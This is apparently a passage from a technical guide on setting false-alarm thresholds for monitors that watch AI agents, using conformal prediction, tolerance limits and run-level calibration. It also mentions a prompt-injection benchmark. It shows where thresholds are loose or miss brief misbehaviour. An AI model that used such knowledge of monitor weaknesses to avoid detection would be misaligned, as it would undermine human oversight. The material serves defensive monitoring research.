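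The mathematics is much older than conformal prediction. In 1941, Samuel Wilks published a paper on sample sizes for tolerance limits, which contain at least a given share of a population with a given confidence. A monitor's threshold is an upper tolerance limit for benign scores. In 1945, Henry Scheffé and John Tukey showed that such limits remain valid when values can tie.

Vovk connected this work to conformal methods. Once the scorer is fixed, the calibration scores are an ordinary sample of numbers, so Wilks's method applies to them. Vovk showed that every inductive conformal predictor therefore already has a high-confidence guarantee, though at a somewhat higher error rate than its nominal one. He gave an exact version, based on the binomial formula above, and a simpler one based on Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average can stray from its expected value. In the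 simpler version, a predictor with nominal level α has an error rate of at most

α + √(ln(1/δ) / (2*n*))

with probability at least 1 − δ. For 999 runs, a nominal level of 5% and 95% confidence, this gives 8.9%. The exact version gives 6.2%.

Tong and colleagues reached the same rule from classification. A Neyman-Pearson classifier minimizes one kind of error (here, missed detections) while keeping the other (false alarms) below a limit. Their "umbrella algorithm" turns any classifier that produces scores into one that stays within the limit with high probability. It trains the classifier on part of the data, scores held-out examples of the class whose error rate is limited, and picks the threshold by rank using the same binomial sum. They also give the formula for the minimum sample size, but they swap the results of two worked examples. A 10% limit at 95% confidence actually needs 29 examples,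 and a 5% limit at 90% confidence needs 45. Researchers still use the algorithm. For example, *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies it to data arranged in multidimensional arrays.

A high-confidence guarantee always implies an average one. Hulsman (2022), in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*, shows that if the false alarm rate is at most α except with probability δ, its average is at most α + δ − αδ, since the rate could be as high as 100% in the exceptional cases. With α and δ both at 5%, this bound is 9.75%. For a threshold set by rank, the Beta distribution gives a much lower figure. A threshold at the company's second largest score has an average false alarm rate of 2%.

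### Why exchangeability is not enough

The high-confidence guarantee requires independent scores because the binomial formula assumes that each calibration run is a separate chance to draw a score from the top 5%. Related runs provide fewer separate chances than the number of runs suggests.

Suppose that the company has an archive of 60 benign runs, which consists of ten different tasks that the agent did six times each. Every repetition of a task gets the same score. The engineers shuffle the archive, calibrate on 59 runs and set the threshold at the highest score. The 60 runs are exchangeable, so the average guarantee holds for the one that is left over. (It can't even raise a false alarm, because at least five copies of it are in the calibration set.)

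But the company wants to know how often the monitor will raise false alarms on new tasks. The threshold is the highest of only ten independent scores. If the ten tasks are a random sample of what employees ask for, the probability that none of them scores in the top 5% is 0.95^10, or about 60%. An engineer who treated the 59 runs as independent would calculate that probability as 4.8%.

Even if the runs in the archive are alike enough to be exchangeable, they may not represent all the work the agent will do. Tong and colleagues list the need for independent examples as a limitation of their algorithm. The simplest remedy is to count each group of related runs as one example, as Gao does, and accept a smaller *n*.

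### Conformal risk control

So far, each benign run has either raised a false alarm or not. But a monitor that blocks single commands might block 2% of the harmless commands in one run and 40% in another, and the company might want to limit the average percentage across runs.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the average guarantee to such costs. Each run has a loss between 0 and 1, here the fraction of harmless commands blocked, and raising the threshold must never increase it. The rule is to choose the lowest threshold at which

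(*L*₁ + *L*₂ + … + *L*ₙ + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

where *L*₁ to *L*ₙ are the losses of the calibration runs. With 99 runs and α = 5%, the blocked fractions can add up to at most 4.

The extra 1 stands for the new run's loss, which is unknown but at most 1. If the engineers knew the true loss, they could use it instead, and the resulting threshold might be lower. That threshold would depend on all *n* + 1 runs in the same way, so the new run's expected loss would be their average, which is at most α. The threshold actually chosen is at least as high, so the expected loss is no greater.

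When every loss is 0 or 1, conformal risk control is the same as the ordinary conformal rule. At most four of the company's runs may score above the threshold, so the threshold is 0.72. Conformal risk control's guarantee also holds only on average over calibration sets, so the expected loss for a single set can exceed the limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method with 1,000 calibration images and a 10% limit on the share of polyp pixels that an image model missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the loss averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, so many splits must have been above 10%.

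*Conformal Risk Control* finds its method far more sample-efficient than high-confidence methods, with a gap to the target that shrinks in proportion to 1/*n* instead of 1/√*n*. Much of this advantage comes from giving a weaker guarantee. A method that has to stay below the target for 95% of calibration sets must leave a margin for the spread between sets, and that spread shrinks only as 1/√*n*.

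The method fails for losses that can rise when the threshold rises, such as the share of alarms that are false. Raising the threshold usually lowers this share, but it can increase it by removing proportionally more true alarms than false ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that for such losses, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the target.

### Learn then Test

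*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) offers a high-confidence method that does not need this condition. Before looking at the calibration data, the engineers list the settings they are willing to use. For each setting, they test the hypothesis that its false alarm rate is above α, and they certify the setting if they reject that hypothesis. They correct for the number of tests so that the probability of certifying any setting with a false alarm rate above α is at most δ.

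Because this holds for all the certified settings at once, the engineers can use the same data to choose among them. This solves the problem in the previous section, where picking a favorite from ten monitor prompts after calibration voided the guarantee. If the engineers certify each prompt at δ/10, they can pick any of the ten. For a 1% limit and 95% confidence overall, this raises the minimum number of benign runs from 299 to 528. The method also works for a monitor with several thresholds, such as one with a quick first stage and a slower second stage, where each setting is a pair of thresholds.

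The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of tests, so each test becomes stricter as the number of settings grows. When the only setting is a threshold, fixed sequence testing avoids this correction. The engineers start with the highest threshold and work down, testing each at the full δ, and stop at the first failure. To certify any bad threshold, they would first have to pass the highest bad one by mistake, which happens with probability at most δ.

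The test itself can take several forms. If *k* calibration runs score above a threshold, the exact binomial p-value is P(Bin(*n*, α) ≤ *k*), the probability of seeing so few if the true rate were α. (This is a p-value for a threshold, unlike the conformal p-value, which belongs to a single run.) The easiest choice, according to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), comes from Hoeffding's inequality:

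*p* = exp(−2*n*(α − *k*/*n*)²)

for *k*/*n* below α. *Learn then Test* mostly relies on a stronger one, the Hoeffding-Bentkus p-value. It is the smaller of two bounds:

exp(−*n* *h*(*k*/*n*, α)) and e × P(Bin(*n*, α) ≤ *k*)

where *h*(*a*, *b*) = *a* log(*a*/*b*) + (1 − *a*) log((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*)), and *h* is again taken for *k*/*n* below α. The second bound is the exact p-value multiplied by e, or about 2.72. For false alarms, which either happen or don't, the exact test is therefore better. The Hoeffding-Bentkus version is useful for losses that come in degrees, for which the exact test is not valid.

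### Four methods on the same runs

The company's 99 runs show how much the choice of method matters. Suppose the engineers consider 101 thresholds, from 1.00 down to 0.00 in steps of 0.01, and test them in that order with α = δ = 5%.

No run scores above 0.91, so every threshold from 0.91 up has an exact p-value of 0.006 and passes. From 0.90 down to 0.84, one run scores above the threshold, and the p-value of 0.039 still passes. At 0.83, two runs score above it, the p-value is 0.12, and the engineers stop. The lowest certified threshold is 0.84, the same one the rank rule gave. The two methods use the same binomial probability, so they agree whenever the steps are fine enough.

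With one run above the threshold, the two parts of the Hoeffding-Bentkus p-value are 0.088 and 0.105. Both are over 0.05, so the engineers have to stop at 0.91. The plain Hoeffding p-value is 0.61 even with no run above the threshold, so that test cannot certify any threshold. The exact test with a Bonferroni correction would also fail, because it requires a p-value of at most 0.05/101, or about 0.0005.

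| Method | Guarantee | Threshold, 99 runs | Average false alarm rate, 99 runs | Rank of threshold, 999 runs | Average false alarm rate, 999 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | Average | 0.72 | 5% | 50th largest | 5.0% |
| Learn then Test, exact binomial | 95% confidence | 0.84 | 2% | 39th largest | 3.9% |
| Learn then Test, Hoeffding-Bentkus | 95% confidence | 0.91 | 1% | 36th largest | 3.6% |
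| Learn then Test, Hoeffding | 95% confidence | None | – | 12th largest | 1.2% |

The average rates treat each threshold as the calibration score at that rank, and the last two columns assume very fine steps. With 999 runs, Hoeffding-Bentkus comes close to the exact test. Plain Hoeffding is still far too strict because it doesn't account for rare events varying less than common ones, and false alarms should be rare.

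### Are guarantees from small calibration sets worth anything?

In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (December 2025), Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues argue that doctors are misled by a claim advocates of conformal prediction often make, that its guarantee holds for calibration sets of any size. They accept the mathematics, but the guarantee is an average over repeated calibrations on fresh data, whereas a clinic calibrates once and then uses the model on many patients.

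One test of this used images of colon tissue. The model had to produce a list of possible tissue types that included the right one at least 90% of the time. With calibration sets of 10 images, the average across sets was above 90%, as the theory promises. But with 19% of those calibration sets, the model's lists included the right type less than 85% of the time. This shortfall disappeared only with calibration sets of 200 images.

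The Beta distribution predicts almost exactly this result. With 10 examples and a 10% error level, the threshold is the most extreme score, and the probability that the error rate exceeds 15% is 0.85^10, or 19.7%. It falls to about 11% with 50 examples and 1.5% with 200. The critique therefore shows that people can easily read too much into the average guarantee, but it does not reveal a flaw in the theory.

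One reply to Kladny and colleagues' argument is to use high-confidence bounds, and they acknowledge that the argument does not generally apply to Learn then Test and related methods. However, they also consider Vovk's high-confidence guarantee and conclude that it becomes useful only with very large calibration sets. That seems too pessimistic for a monitor. The guarantee is weak if the operator keeps the ordinary conformal threshold. With 10 examples and a nominal error of 10%, the 95% confidence bound is 26%. But if the operator raises the threshold, 59 examples are enough to guarantee a false alarm rate of at most 5% with the same confidence. Getting close to the full 5%, to avoid losing detection unnecessarily, takes a thousand or more examples.

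The critique holds for very small calibration sets. With 10 benign examples, the high-confidence rule fails because no rank gives 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is at most 10%. Vovk conceded this in 2012, writing that with a small training set one has to settle for the average guarantee or give up on formal guarantees.

The average guarantee can still suit someone who calibrates many monitors. A vendor that sets a separate threshold for each of 1,000 similar customers, using 99 separate runs for each, can expect an overall false alarm rate of about 5%, because lucky and unlucky calibration sets balance out. But this average doesn't help an individual customer whose rate is 9%.

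In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023) defend the average guarantee for systems that warn drivers of danger, where the goal is to limit missed alarms. They argue that an individual driver rarely faces more than one potential collision, so it matters little to that driver whether failures tend to occur together. They acknowledge that a company with a large fleet may find the guarantee less reassuring. Someone who runs one monitor on thousands of agent runs is in much the same position as that company.

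Luo and colleagues also argue that high-confidence guarantees need far more data, in proportion to 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, where ε is the highest acceptable rate of missed alarms. The 1/ε² comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which they use for the comparison. At 95% confidence, it requires 600 examples for ε = 5% and 14,979 for ε = 1%, even if the system misses none of them. The exact binomial calculation requires only 59 and 299, about three times the minimum without the high-confidence requirement.

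### What too few examples make impossible

Luo and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the false alarm rate of a warning system that has very few examples to work from. Suppose the system has *T* examples of unsafe situations, bases its decision only on how a new score ranks among them, and must miss at most a fraction ε of unsafe situations, whatever the distribution of scores. Then it must raise an alarm in at least 1 − (*T* + 1)ε of safe situations. With nine unsafe examples and ε = 5%, it raises a false alarm in at least half of safe situations.

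The reason is again that a new unsafe situation is equally likely to have any of the *T* + 1 possible ranks. If the system has probability *s* of raising no alarm at some rank, it misses at least *s*/(*T* + 1) of unsafe situations. Keeping the miss rate at or below ε therefore requires *s* to be at most (*T* + 1)ε. The system must then raise an alarm with probability at least 1 − (*T* + 1)ε at every rank, including those of safe situations. Luo and colleagues conjecture that the limit also holds for systems that use the scores themselves.

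The same argument with the roles reversed limits detection. A monitor that has *n* benign examples, uses only ranks and must keep its average false alarm rate at or below α can detect at most a fraction (*n* + 1)α of misbehavior. With 50 examples and a 1% limit, the maximum is 51%, which random tie-breaking achieved with a perfect scorer in the previous section. With nine examples and the same limit, the maximum is 10%.

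## Getting more from very few examples

Suppose the company has just deployed a new agent and its engineers have read only 50 benign runs. For a 5% false alarm rate, the ordinary rank rule puts the threshold at the second largest score. For a 1% rate, the rule never lets the monitor raise an alarm. Statisticians have proposed several ways to do better with 30 to 100 examples, but most of them weaken the guarantee or add an assumption.

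### Training and calibrating on the same runs

Some monitors learn what normal work looks like from benign runs. If the engineers split their 50 runs into 25 for training and 25 for calibration, both steps have little data. Resampling methods use all 50 runs for both steps.

The leave-one-out method trains 50 models, each on 49 runs, and scores every run with the model that was not trained on it. The basic version then trains a final model on all 50 runs, scores the new run with it, and computes the p-value by comparing that score with the 50 held-out scores. The "plus" version instead scores the new run with all 50 models and compares each model's score for the new run with its score for the run it was not trained on. At a 5% level, the monitor raises an alarm if the new run scores higher in at least 49 of the 50 comparisons.

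Training 50 models can take a lot of compute. The cross-conformal method divides the runs into, say, ten groups of five and trains only ten models, each on all the groups but one. The bootstrap method draws many random samples of 50 runs with replacement, trains a model on each, and scores each run with the models whose samples did not include it.

None of these methods keeps the exact guarantee, because the scores no longer come from one fixed scorer. *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* treats their p-values as approximate conformal p-values. But the leave-one-out plus version has a weaker bound, which follows from Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues' argument for prediction in *Predictive inference with the jackknife+* (2021).

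Suppose we add a benign new run to the 50 and compare every pair of these 51 runs using a model trained on the other 49. A run is extreme if it outscores all but at most one of the others, and the monitor raises an alarm when the new run is extreme. In any pair of extreme runs, at least one fails to outscore the other. If there are *m* extreme runs, they form *m*(*m* − 1)/2 pairs, but each run can have at most one such failure, so there are at most *m* failures and *m* is at most 3. The new run is equally likely to be any of the 51, so the false alarm rate is at most 3/51, or 5.9%. In general, with *k* equal to α(*n* + 1) rounded down, the bound is (2*k* − 1)/(*n* + 1), which is less than 2α. The bound holds if the runs are exchangeable and the training method ignores their order.

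The basic version has no such bound. With a contrived scorer that gives every run a 1 after training on 50 runs and a 0 after training on 49, it would raise an alarm on every run. It is reliable only if the scorer is stable, meaning that removing a few runs from training barely changes its scores.

*Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* tested the methods on eight public datasets. It applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to batches of p-values to limit the expected share of alarms that are false to 10%, and did not measure false alarm rates for single cases. The table shows the detection rate, followed by the share of alarms that were false, on the four smallest datasets for a detector that compares each case with its nearest neighbors. All resampling results are for plus versions.

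| Dataset | Separate calibration set | Leave-one-out | Ten groups | Bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WBC | 7.2% / 3.4% | 60.4% / 6.1% | 58.6% / 5.8% | 63.8% / 7.8% |
| Ionosphere | 0.6% / 0.3% | 27.5% / 6.1% | 25.9% / 6.1% | 24.8% / 4.7% |
| WDBC | 38.2% / 7.6% | 77.2% / 8.7% | 77.1% / 8.4% | 78.2% / 9.2% |
| Breast | 34.7% / 4.6% | 76.6% / 8.0% | 73.9% / 7.6% | 77.0% / 8.1% |

About 10% of the test cases were anomalies, so these figures imply that very roughly 1% of benign cases or fewer raised an alarm.

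Much of the large gain in detection probably comes from the batch procedure, which needs p-values of 1% or less to flag the most anomalous 10% of a batch at a 10% target. The WBC experiments had at most 111 benign examples. With half set aside for calibration, the lowest possible p-value is about 1.8%, but using all of them lowers it to 0.9%. A monitor that tests single runs at a 5% level doesn't need p-values this low, so it would probably gain less. The advantage also shrank with more data. On a satellite dataset with 6,435 cases, the Isolation Forest detector found 39.4% of anomalies with a separate calibration set and 40.0% with the bootstrap.

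The one clear failure was in a basic version with the bootstrap and a third detector, where 18.9% of alarms on one dataset were false, nearly twice the target. With the plus version, 7.6% were false.

Resampling doesn't help if the monitor is a language model with a fixed prompt, because that monitor needs no benign runs for training and all 50 can already go into calibration.

### Correcting the level for a small sample

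The engineers can instead make a claim that their 50 runs support. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) proposes a small-sample correction that amounts to the high-confidence rank rule from the previous section. With 100 benign runs, a 10% limit and 95% confidence, it moves the threshold from the tenth largest score to the fifth largest, which lowers the average false alarm rate to about 5%.

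Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues also reverse the calculation to find what an existing threshold guarantees. At 95% confidence, a threshold set at the highest benign score limits the false alarm rate to 9.5% with 30 runs, 5.8% with 50 and 3.0% with 100. The only new assumption is that the runs are independent.

*Few-shot Conformal Prediction with Auxiliary Tasks* (Fisch, Schuster and colleagues, 2021) mentions two other small-sample fixes, interpolating between calibration scores and redefining the p-value. It calls both of them heuristics because neither has a finite-sample guarantee.

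### Extending the tail beyond the highest score

The only threshold the rank rule can set above the highest calibration score is one that never raises an alarm. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare large values such as floods, can set a finite threshold above that score. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) applies the theory to conformal thresholds and tests it on forecasts of river flow.

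The method picks a fairly high score *u* and fits a curve, the generalized Pareto distribution, to the scores above it. If a fraction ζ of benign runs scores above *u*, the probability of scoring above some higher value *y* is approximately

ζ × (1 + ξ(*y* − *u*)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale of the tail and ξ its shape, with a larger ξ meaning that very high scores are more common. Solving for *y* gives the threshold for a false alarm rate of α:

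*u* + (σ/ξ) × ((ζ/α)^ξ − 1)

Suppose ten of the 50 runs score above 2.0, on a scale with no upper limit, and σ is 0.5. The company wants a false alarm rate of 0.1%, for which the rank rule would need 999 runs. If ξ is close to 0, the formula gives a threshold of 4.65. If ξ is 0.2, the threshold is 6.7, and if ξ is −0.2, it is 3.6. With only ten scores in the tail, the standard error of ξ is about 0.3, so the engineers can't tell which of these cases applies. If they choose 4.65 and ξ is really 0.2, the false alarm rate is 0.54%, more than five times the target.

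To guard against this danger, Pasche and colleagues propose setting the threshold at the upper end of a confidence interval. They prove that this keeps the false alarm rate at or below α if the interval is correct. For a target of 0.1%, the engineers could take a 99.95% confidence interval for the score that 0.05% of benign runs exceed. But the standard ways of computing such intervals are only approximately correct, and the approximation relies on having many scores in the tail. Pasche and colleagues also warn that the method they consider most conservative can have numerical problems with small samples and very low error rates. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026), a review, describes the method's coverage as asymptotic, meaning it holds in the limit of large samples, and only under certain assumptions.

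A fitted tail also depends on the scale of the scores. Squaring every score doesn't affect a rank rule, but it changes the fitted curve and can change which runs raise an alarm. A smooth curve also fits poorly when many scores are tied, as when they take only ten distinct values.

Hennhöfer and colleagues describe software that offers a related method, which smooths the whole distribution of calibration scores and can produce arbitrarily small p-values. They say that these p-values are not conformal and have no finite-sample guarantee. With 50 runs, a threshold from either kind of curve is best treated as an estimate to check against later benign runs.

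### Borrowing from synthetic or unread runs

The company could have its agent work through thousands of invented tasks and calibrate on those runs too. Simply mixing them with the real runs is risky, because invented tasks may be easier and produce lower scores. Even realistic data can mislead, as in one image experiment where calibrating only on convincing computer-generated pictures of Siberian huskies gave an error rate of about 40% instead of 5%.

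*Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (Bashari, Lotan and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to use synthetic data safely. For each rank a new score could have among the real scores, the method computes a window of ranks among the synthetic scores where the new score would probably fall if real and synthetic scores had the same distribution. It then moves the new score to the closest synthetic score in the window for its actual rank and compares the result with a threshold set on the synthetic data.

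The procedure amounts to using the synthetic threshold but keeping it between two limits set by the real scores. In their main image tests, Bashari and colleagues had 15 real examples, 1,000 synthetic ones and a 5% target, so the lower limit was the highest real score and there was no upper limit. A monitor in the same position would use the synthetic threshold or the highest real score, whichever is higher. Its false alarm rate would then be at most 1/16, or 6.25%, however bad the synthetic data are. With the 15 real examples alone, it could not raise any alarms at a 5% level.

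This worst-case bound holds if the real runs are exchangeable with the new one and no synthetic scores are tied. Adding a tiny amount of random noise to the scores breaks any ties. Engineers can pick the synthetic runs that most resemble the real ones, as long as they decide in advance how many to pick. Bashari and colleagues prove another bound that gets tighter as the real and synthetic distributions get closer. But its margin includes the probability that a score falls outside its window. They set that probability at 40% in their tests, so the worst-case bound is the useful one there.

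*General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (Bashari, Lee and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to other statistical tests, including anomaly detection. The user chooses a target false alarm rate α and an extra allowance ε. The monitor raises an alarm if the real data alone justify one at level α, or if the pooled real and synthetic data justify one at level α and the real data alone justify one at level α + ε. The false alarm rate is at most α + ε regardless of the quality of the synthetic data, and close to α if the synthetic data are good.

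One of their experiments resembles the company's situation. It used 40 clean examples and 2,500 unlabeled ones, 5% of which were anomalies. A detector removed the most suspicious 2.5% of the unlabeled examples, and the method treated the rest as synthetic benign data. With α = 2% and ε = 1%, the false alarm rate was close to 2%, and the detection rate was much higher than with the 40 examples alone. The company could do the same with 50 runs that engineers have read and thousands of unread ones.

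The allowance is unavoidable. Bashari and colleagues prove that if a method must stay within α for every possible synthetic dataset, some method that ignores the synthetic data can do essentially as well. Their threshold is never lower than the one from real data at level α + ε. So if the company has a hard limit of 5% and sets α + ε to 5%, synthetic data cannot help it detect more than the ordinary 5% rule would. Synthetic data can still give the company a lower false alarm rate that depends less on which 50 runs the engineers happened to read.

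### Borrowing from related tasks

A vendor that monitors agents for many customers may have thousands of benign runs from each existing customer but only 30 from a new one. Fisch and colleagues developed a method for this kind of problem. It trains a model on some of the existing customers to predict a suitable threshold from 30 runs. It then applies the model to other existing customers, measures the resulting false alarm rates, and corrects all the predicted thresholds by shifting them by the same amount.

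The vendor calculates the size of the shift with the conformal risk control formula, using customers in place of runs and their false alarm rates as the losses. It therefore needs at least 19 customers in this last step for a 5% level. The new customer must be exchangeable with them, which would fail if it were the vendor's first hospital. The formula also assumes that the vendor knows each existing customer's false alarm rate. If the vendor estimates these rates from samples of runs, the guarantee holds on average over those samples.

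Even then, the bound applies only to the average false alarm rate across customers. It allows one customer in 20 to get a false alarm on every run if the others get none. The new customer's false alarm rate approaches the target as its number of runs grows, but only if the threshold predictor becomes accurate.

Fisch and colleagues tested the method on prediction tasks, where the aim is a short list of answers that includes the right one. In one test, a model had to choose which of ten types of relationship linked two things named in a sentence, given 16 examples of each type. At a 95% target, ordinary conformal prediction always listed all ten types. The new method listed 1.65 types on average and included the right one 95% of the time.

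### Certifying no threshold

These guarantees may all fall short of what the company needs. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* notes that it could be seen as a limitation or a strength that conformal methods cannot make very confident statements. If 50 runs cannot support a 1% limit, the engineers can say so and not allow the monitor to block anything. The monitor can still rank runs by score, and staff can read as many of the highest-ranked ones as they have time for.

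Reading more runs may also take less work than any of the methods above. Nine more randomly chosen benign runs would be enough to limit the false alarm rate to 5% with 95% confidence, and another 40 after that would be enough to limit it to 1% on average.

| Option | Data used | Guarantee on the false alarm rate | Added assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rank rule | Benign runs kept out of training | At most α on average | None beyond exchangeability |
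| Leave-one-out, plus version | All benign runs, for training and calibration | Less than 2α on average | Training ignores the order of runs |
| Ten groups or bootstrap, plus version | Same | None at level α | Stable scorer |
| Basic resampling versions | Same | None | Stable scorer, more critically |
| Small-sample correction | Benign runs kept out of training | At most α with chosen confidence | Independent runs |
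| Fitted tail | Mainly the highest benign scores | Approximate, for large samples | Tail follows the fitted curve |
| Synthetic or unread runs | Benign runs plus the extra runs | At most α + ε on average | None about the extra runs |
| Related tasks | A few benign runs plus many from other customers | At most α, averaged over customers | Exchangeable customers |
| No certified threshold | Any | None | None |

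## From single checks to whole agent runs

So far, the company's monitor has given each run one score. Many monitors instead check an agent repeatedly during a run, for example before every command, and each check is another chance for a false alarm. A monitor with a low false alarm rate per check can therefore still interrupt a large share of benign runs.

### How false alarms add up

Suppose each check of a benign run has probability *p* of raising a false alarm, and the checks are independent. All *m* checks stay silent with probability (1 − *p*)^*m*, so the probability of at least one false alarm in the run is

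1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*

| Rate per check | 5 checks | 10 checks | 20 checks | 100 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 18.2% | 63.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 9.5% |

By this formula, Claude Code's auto mode, which has a false alarm rate of 0.4% per tool call, would raise at least one false alarm in a third of benign sessions with 100 calls.

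Checks within a run are rarely independent. Gao notes that without independence, the false alarm rate per run can be anywhere from *p* to *mp* (or to 100%, if *mp* is larger). It is at least *p* because a false alarm at the first check is already a false alarm for the run. It is at most *mp* because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. The rate is exactly *p* if every check in a run gives the same score, and exactly *mp* if no run has more than one false alarm. With ten checks at 5% each, the rate per run is between 5% and 50%. In practice it is probably below the 40% for independent checks, because a run with one odd-looking command often has several.

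One safe fix is to divide the acceptable false alarm rate per run by the number of checks. For runs of up to 100 checks, a limit of 0.05% per check keeps the rate per run at or below 5%, however the checks depend on each other. But the rank rule needs at least 1,999 benign examples to meet that limit. The resulting threshold is also much stricter than necessary if false alarms tend to occur in the same few runs.

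### Choosing the alarm unit

The alarm unit is the unit in which the operator counts false alarms, such as a single command or a whole run. It should match the consequences of an alarm. If an alarm only blocks one command and the agent usually finds another way, the command is a sensible unit. If an alarm ends the run or sends its transcript to a reviewer, the unit should be the run. If users often have the agent try the same task several times, it may make sense to treat all the attempts as one unit.

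Gao made this last choice in a test with AgentDojo, a benchmark in which some of the tool results an agent reads contain malicious instructions. The agent attempted each case ten times, and a case counted as a false alarm if the monitor flagged any attempt in which the agent had not carried out those instructions. The resulting rate suits a system that may retry a task. Gao warns that it doesn't estimate the false alarm rate for a single attempt, or for a system that stops at the first alarm. Results varied sharply with the number of attempts per case, so a researcher who chose the unit after seeing the results could pick the one that made the monitor look best.

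Larger units also leave fewer examples. Gao's test data for a web-browsing agent contained 2,237 scored moments from 173 runs, but the unit was the task template, and only 28 templates had a benign run.

A false alarm guarantee stated per run covers only runs that stay benign to the end. So if a monitor raises an alarm at the third step for no good reason and the agent misbehaves at the fiftieth, the alarm counts as a detection.

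### Why many steps are not many examples

The company's 99 benign runs might contain 100 steps each, or 9,900 in total. If each step counted as a separate calibration example, there would be more than enough for a limit of 0.05% per step, and the rank rule would put the threshold at the fourth largest step score.

But suppose that all the steps in a run get the same score, perhaps because the monitor mostly reacts to the type of task. The engineers then have only 99 independent scores, each repeated 100 times, and the four largest step scores all come from the highest-scoring run. A new run exceeds that run's score with probability 1/100, and when it does, all its steps raise alarms. The false alarm rate per step is therefore 1%, 20 times the intended level.

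Real steps are less alike than this, so 9,900 of them carry more information than 99. How much more depends on how strongly the steps in a run are related. The engineers would have to estimate that, and the guarantee would then depend on their estimate.

Even an accurate false alarm rate per step doesn't determine the rate per run. At a 5% level per step, the threshold would be the 495th largest step score, with 494 steps above it. The monitor would raise an alarm on about 5% of benign runs if those steps all belonged to five runs, but on nearly all benign runs if they were spread over all 99 runs.

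### Calibrating on the highest score in each run

The solution is to apply the rank rule to the highest score from each of the 99 benign runs. A monitor with a fixed threshold raises an alarm during a run exactly when the run's highest score is above the threshold. If the runs are exchangeable, so are their highest scores, and everything in the previous sections applies with runs as the examples. The steps within a run can depend on each other in any way, and runs can differ in length.

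*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to monitor robots. Gao and Schirmer and colleagues also calibrate on whole units. The minimum numbers of examples from the earlier sections now apply to runs, however many steps each run has.

The monitor can compare each new score with the threshold and raise an alarm immediately, without waiting for the run to end. Checking more often needs no further correction, because the engineers took the highest score from the same number of checks in each calibration run. However, more checks tend to raise the threshold, which makes brief misbehavior harder to detect.

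The calibration runs need to be complete. If an older monitor stopped some of them early, their highest recorded scores may be too low, which may make the new threshold too low as well. The threshold may also be too low if the engineers calibrate on runs limited to 100 steps and later let the agent take 500.

The guarantee is also an average over short and long runs. Suppose half of the benign runs have 10 steps and half have 200, and each step independently has a 0.05% chance of a false alarm. The monitor then raises a false alarm on 0.5% of the short runs and 9.5% of the long ones, or 5% overall. People who give the agent long tasks get almost all the false alarms. The company could calibrate separately for short and long tasks, but only if it can tell them apart before the run starts.

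### Thresholds that change over time

A fixed threshold can miss unusual scores when benign scores change predictably during a run. Suppose benign scores are usually around 0.2 in the first few steps and around 0.5 later, when the agent is doing more complicated work. A fixed threshold has to be high enough to avoid false alarms in the later steps, perhaps 0.8. The monitor would then not flag a score of 0.6 at the third step, even though it would be very unusual.

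A conformal band replaces the fixed threshold with one that varies by step. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, use a band to detect failures in robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They build the band from successful runs, extending the shorter ones by repeating their final score:

1. They use 30% of the runs to compute the average score μₜ at each step *t*, and a spread σₜ, which is the largest distance from that average after they leave out the most extreme runs.
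2. For each of the other runs, they compute (score − μₜ)/σₜ at every step and keep the highest value.
3. They set *h* at the 1 − α quantile of these highest values. (For an exact finite-sample guarantee, *h* should come from the conformal rank rule.)
4. The threshold at step *t* is μₜ + *h*σₜ.

The second step shows that a band is another version of the run-maximum rule. It rescales each score by what is normal at that point in a run, then calibrates on the highest rescaled score in each run. It therefore gives the same guarantee per run, even if μₜ and σₜ are poor estimates, as long as they come from separate runs. Using separate runs for these estimates leaves fewer for calibration.

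Whether a band improves detection depends on the scores. Park and colleagues compared a band with a constant conformal threshold on two robot models that did household tasks in simulation. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs without a false alarm. For OpenVLA on familiar tasks, the two methods performed almost the same, with 85.2% for the band and 85.0% for the constant threshold. For π0, the band reached 88.5% and the constant threshold 72.9%. Park and colleagues don't say whether they set the constant threshold using the highest score of each run, so part of this gap may come from how they set it.

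Podolinsky and colleagues got the opposite result. Their monitor is a small neural network that reads the internal activations of a robot model, and they calibrated it in several ways across 14 experiments. They counted a failure as detected only if the alarm came no later than the mistake that caused the failure. The table shows the average results on new runs of familiar tasks.

| Target false alarm rate | Run maximum: false alarms | Run maximum: early detection | Band: false alarms | Band: early detection |
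|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.3% | 53.4% | 9.8% | 33.9% |
| 20% | 19.2% | 72.9% | 18.0% | 54.4% |
| 30% | 28.6% | 83.1% | 27.8% | 71.2% |
| 50% | 46.1% | 92.1% | 49.0% | 90.6% |

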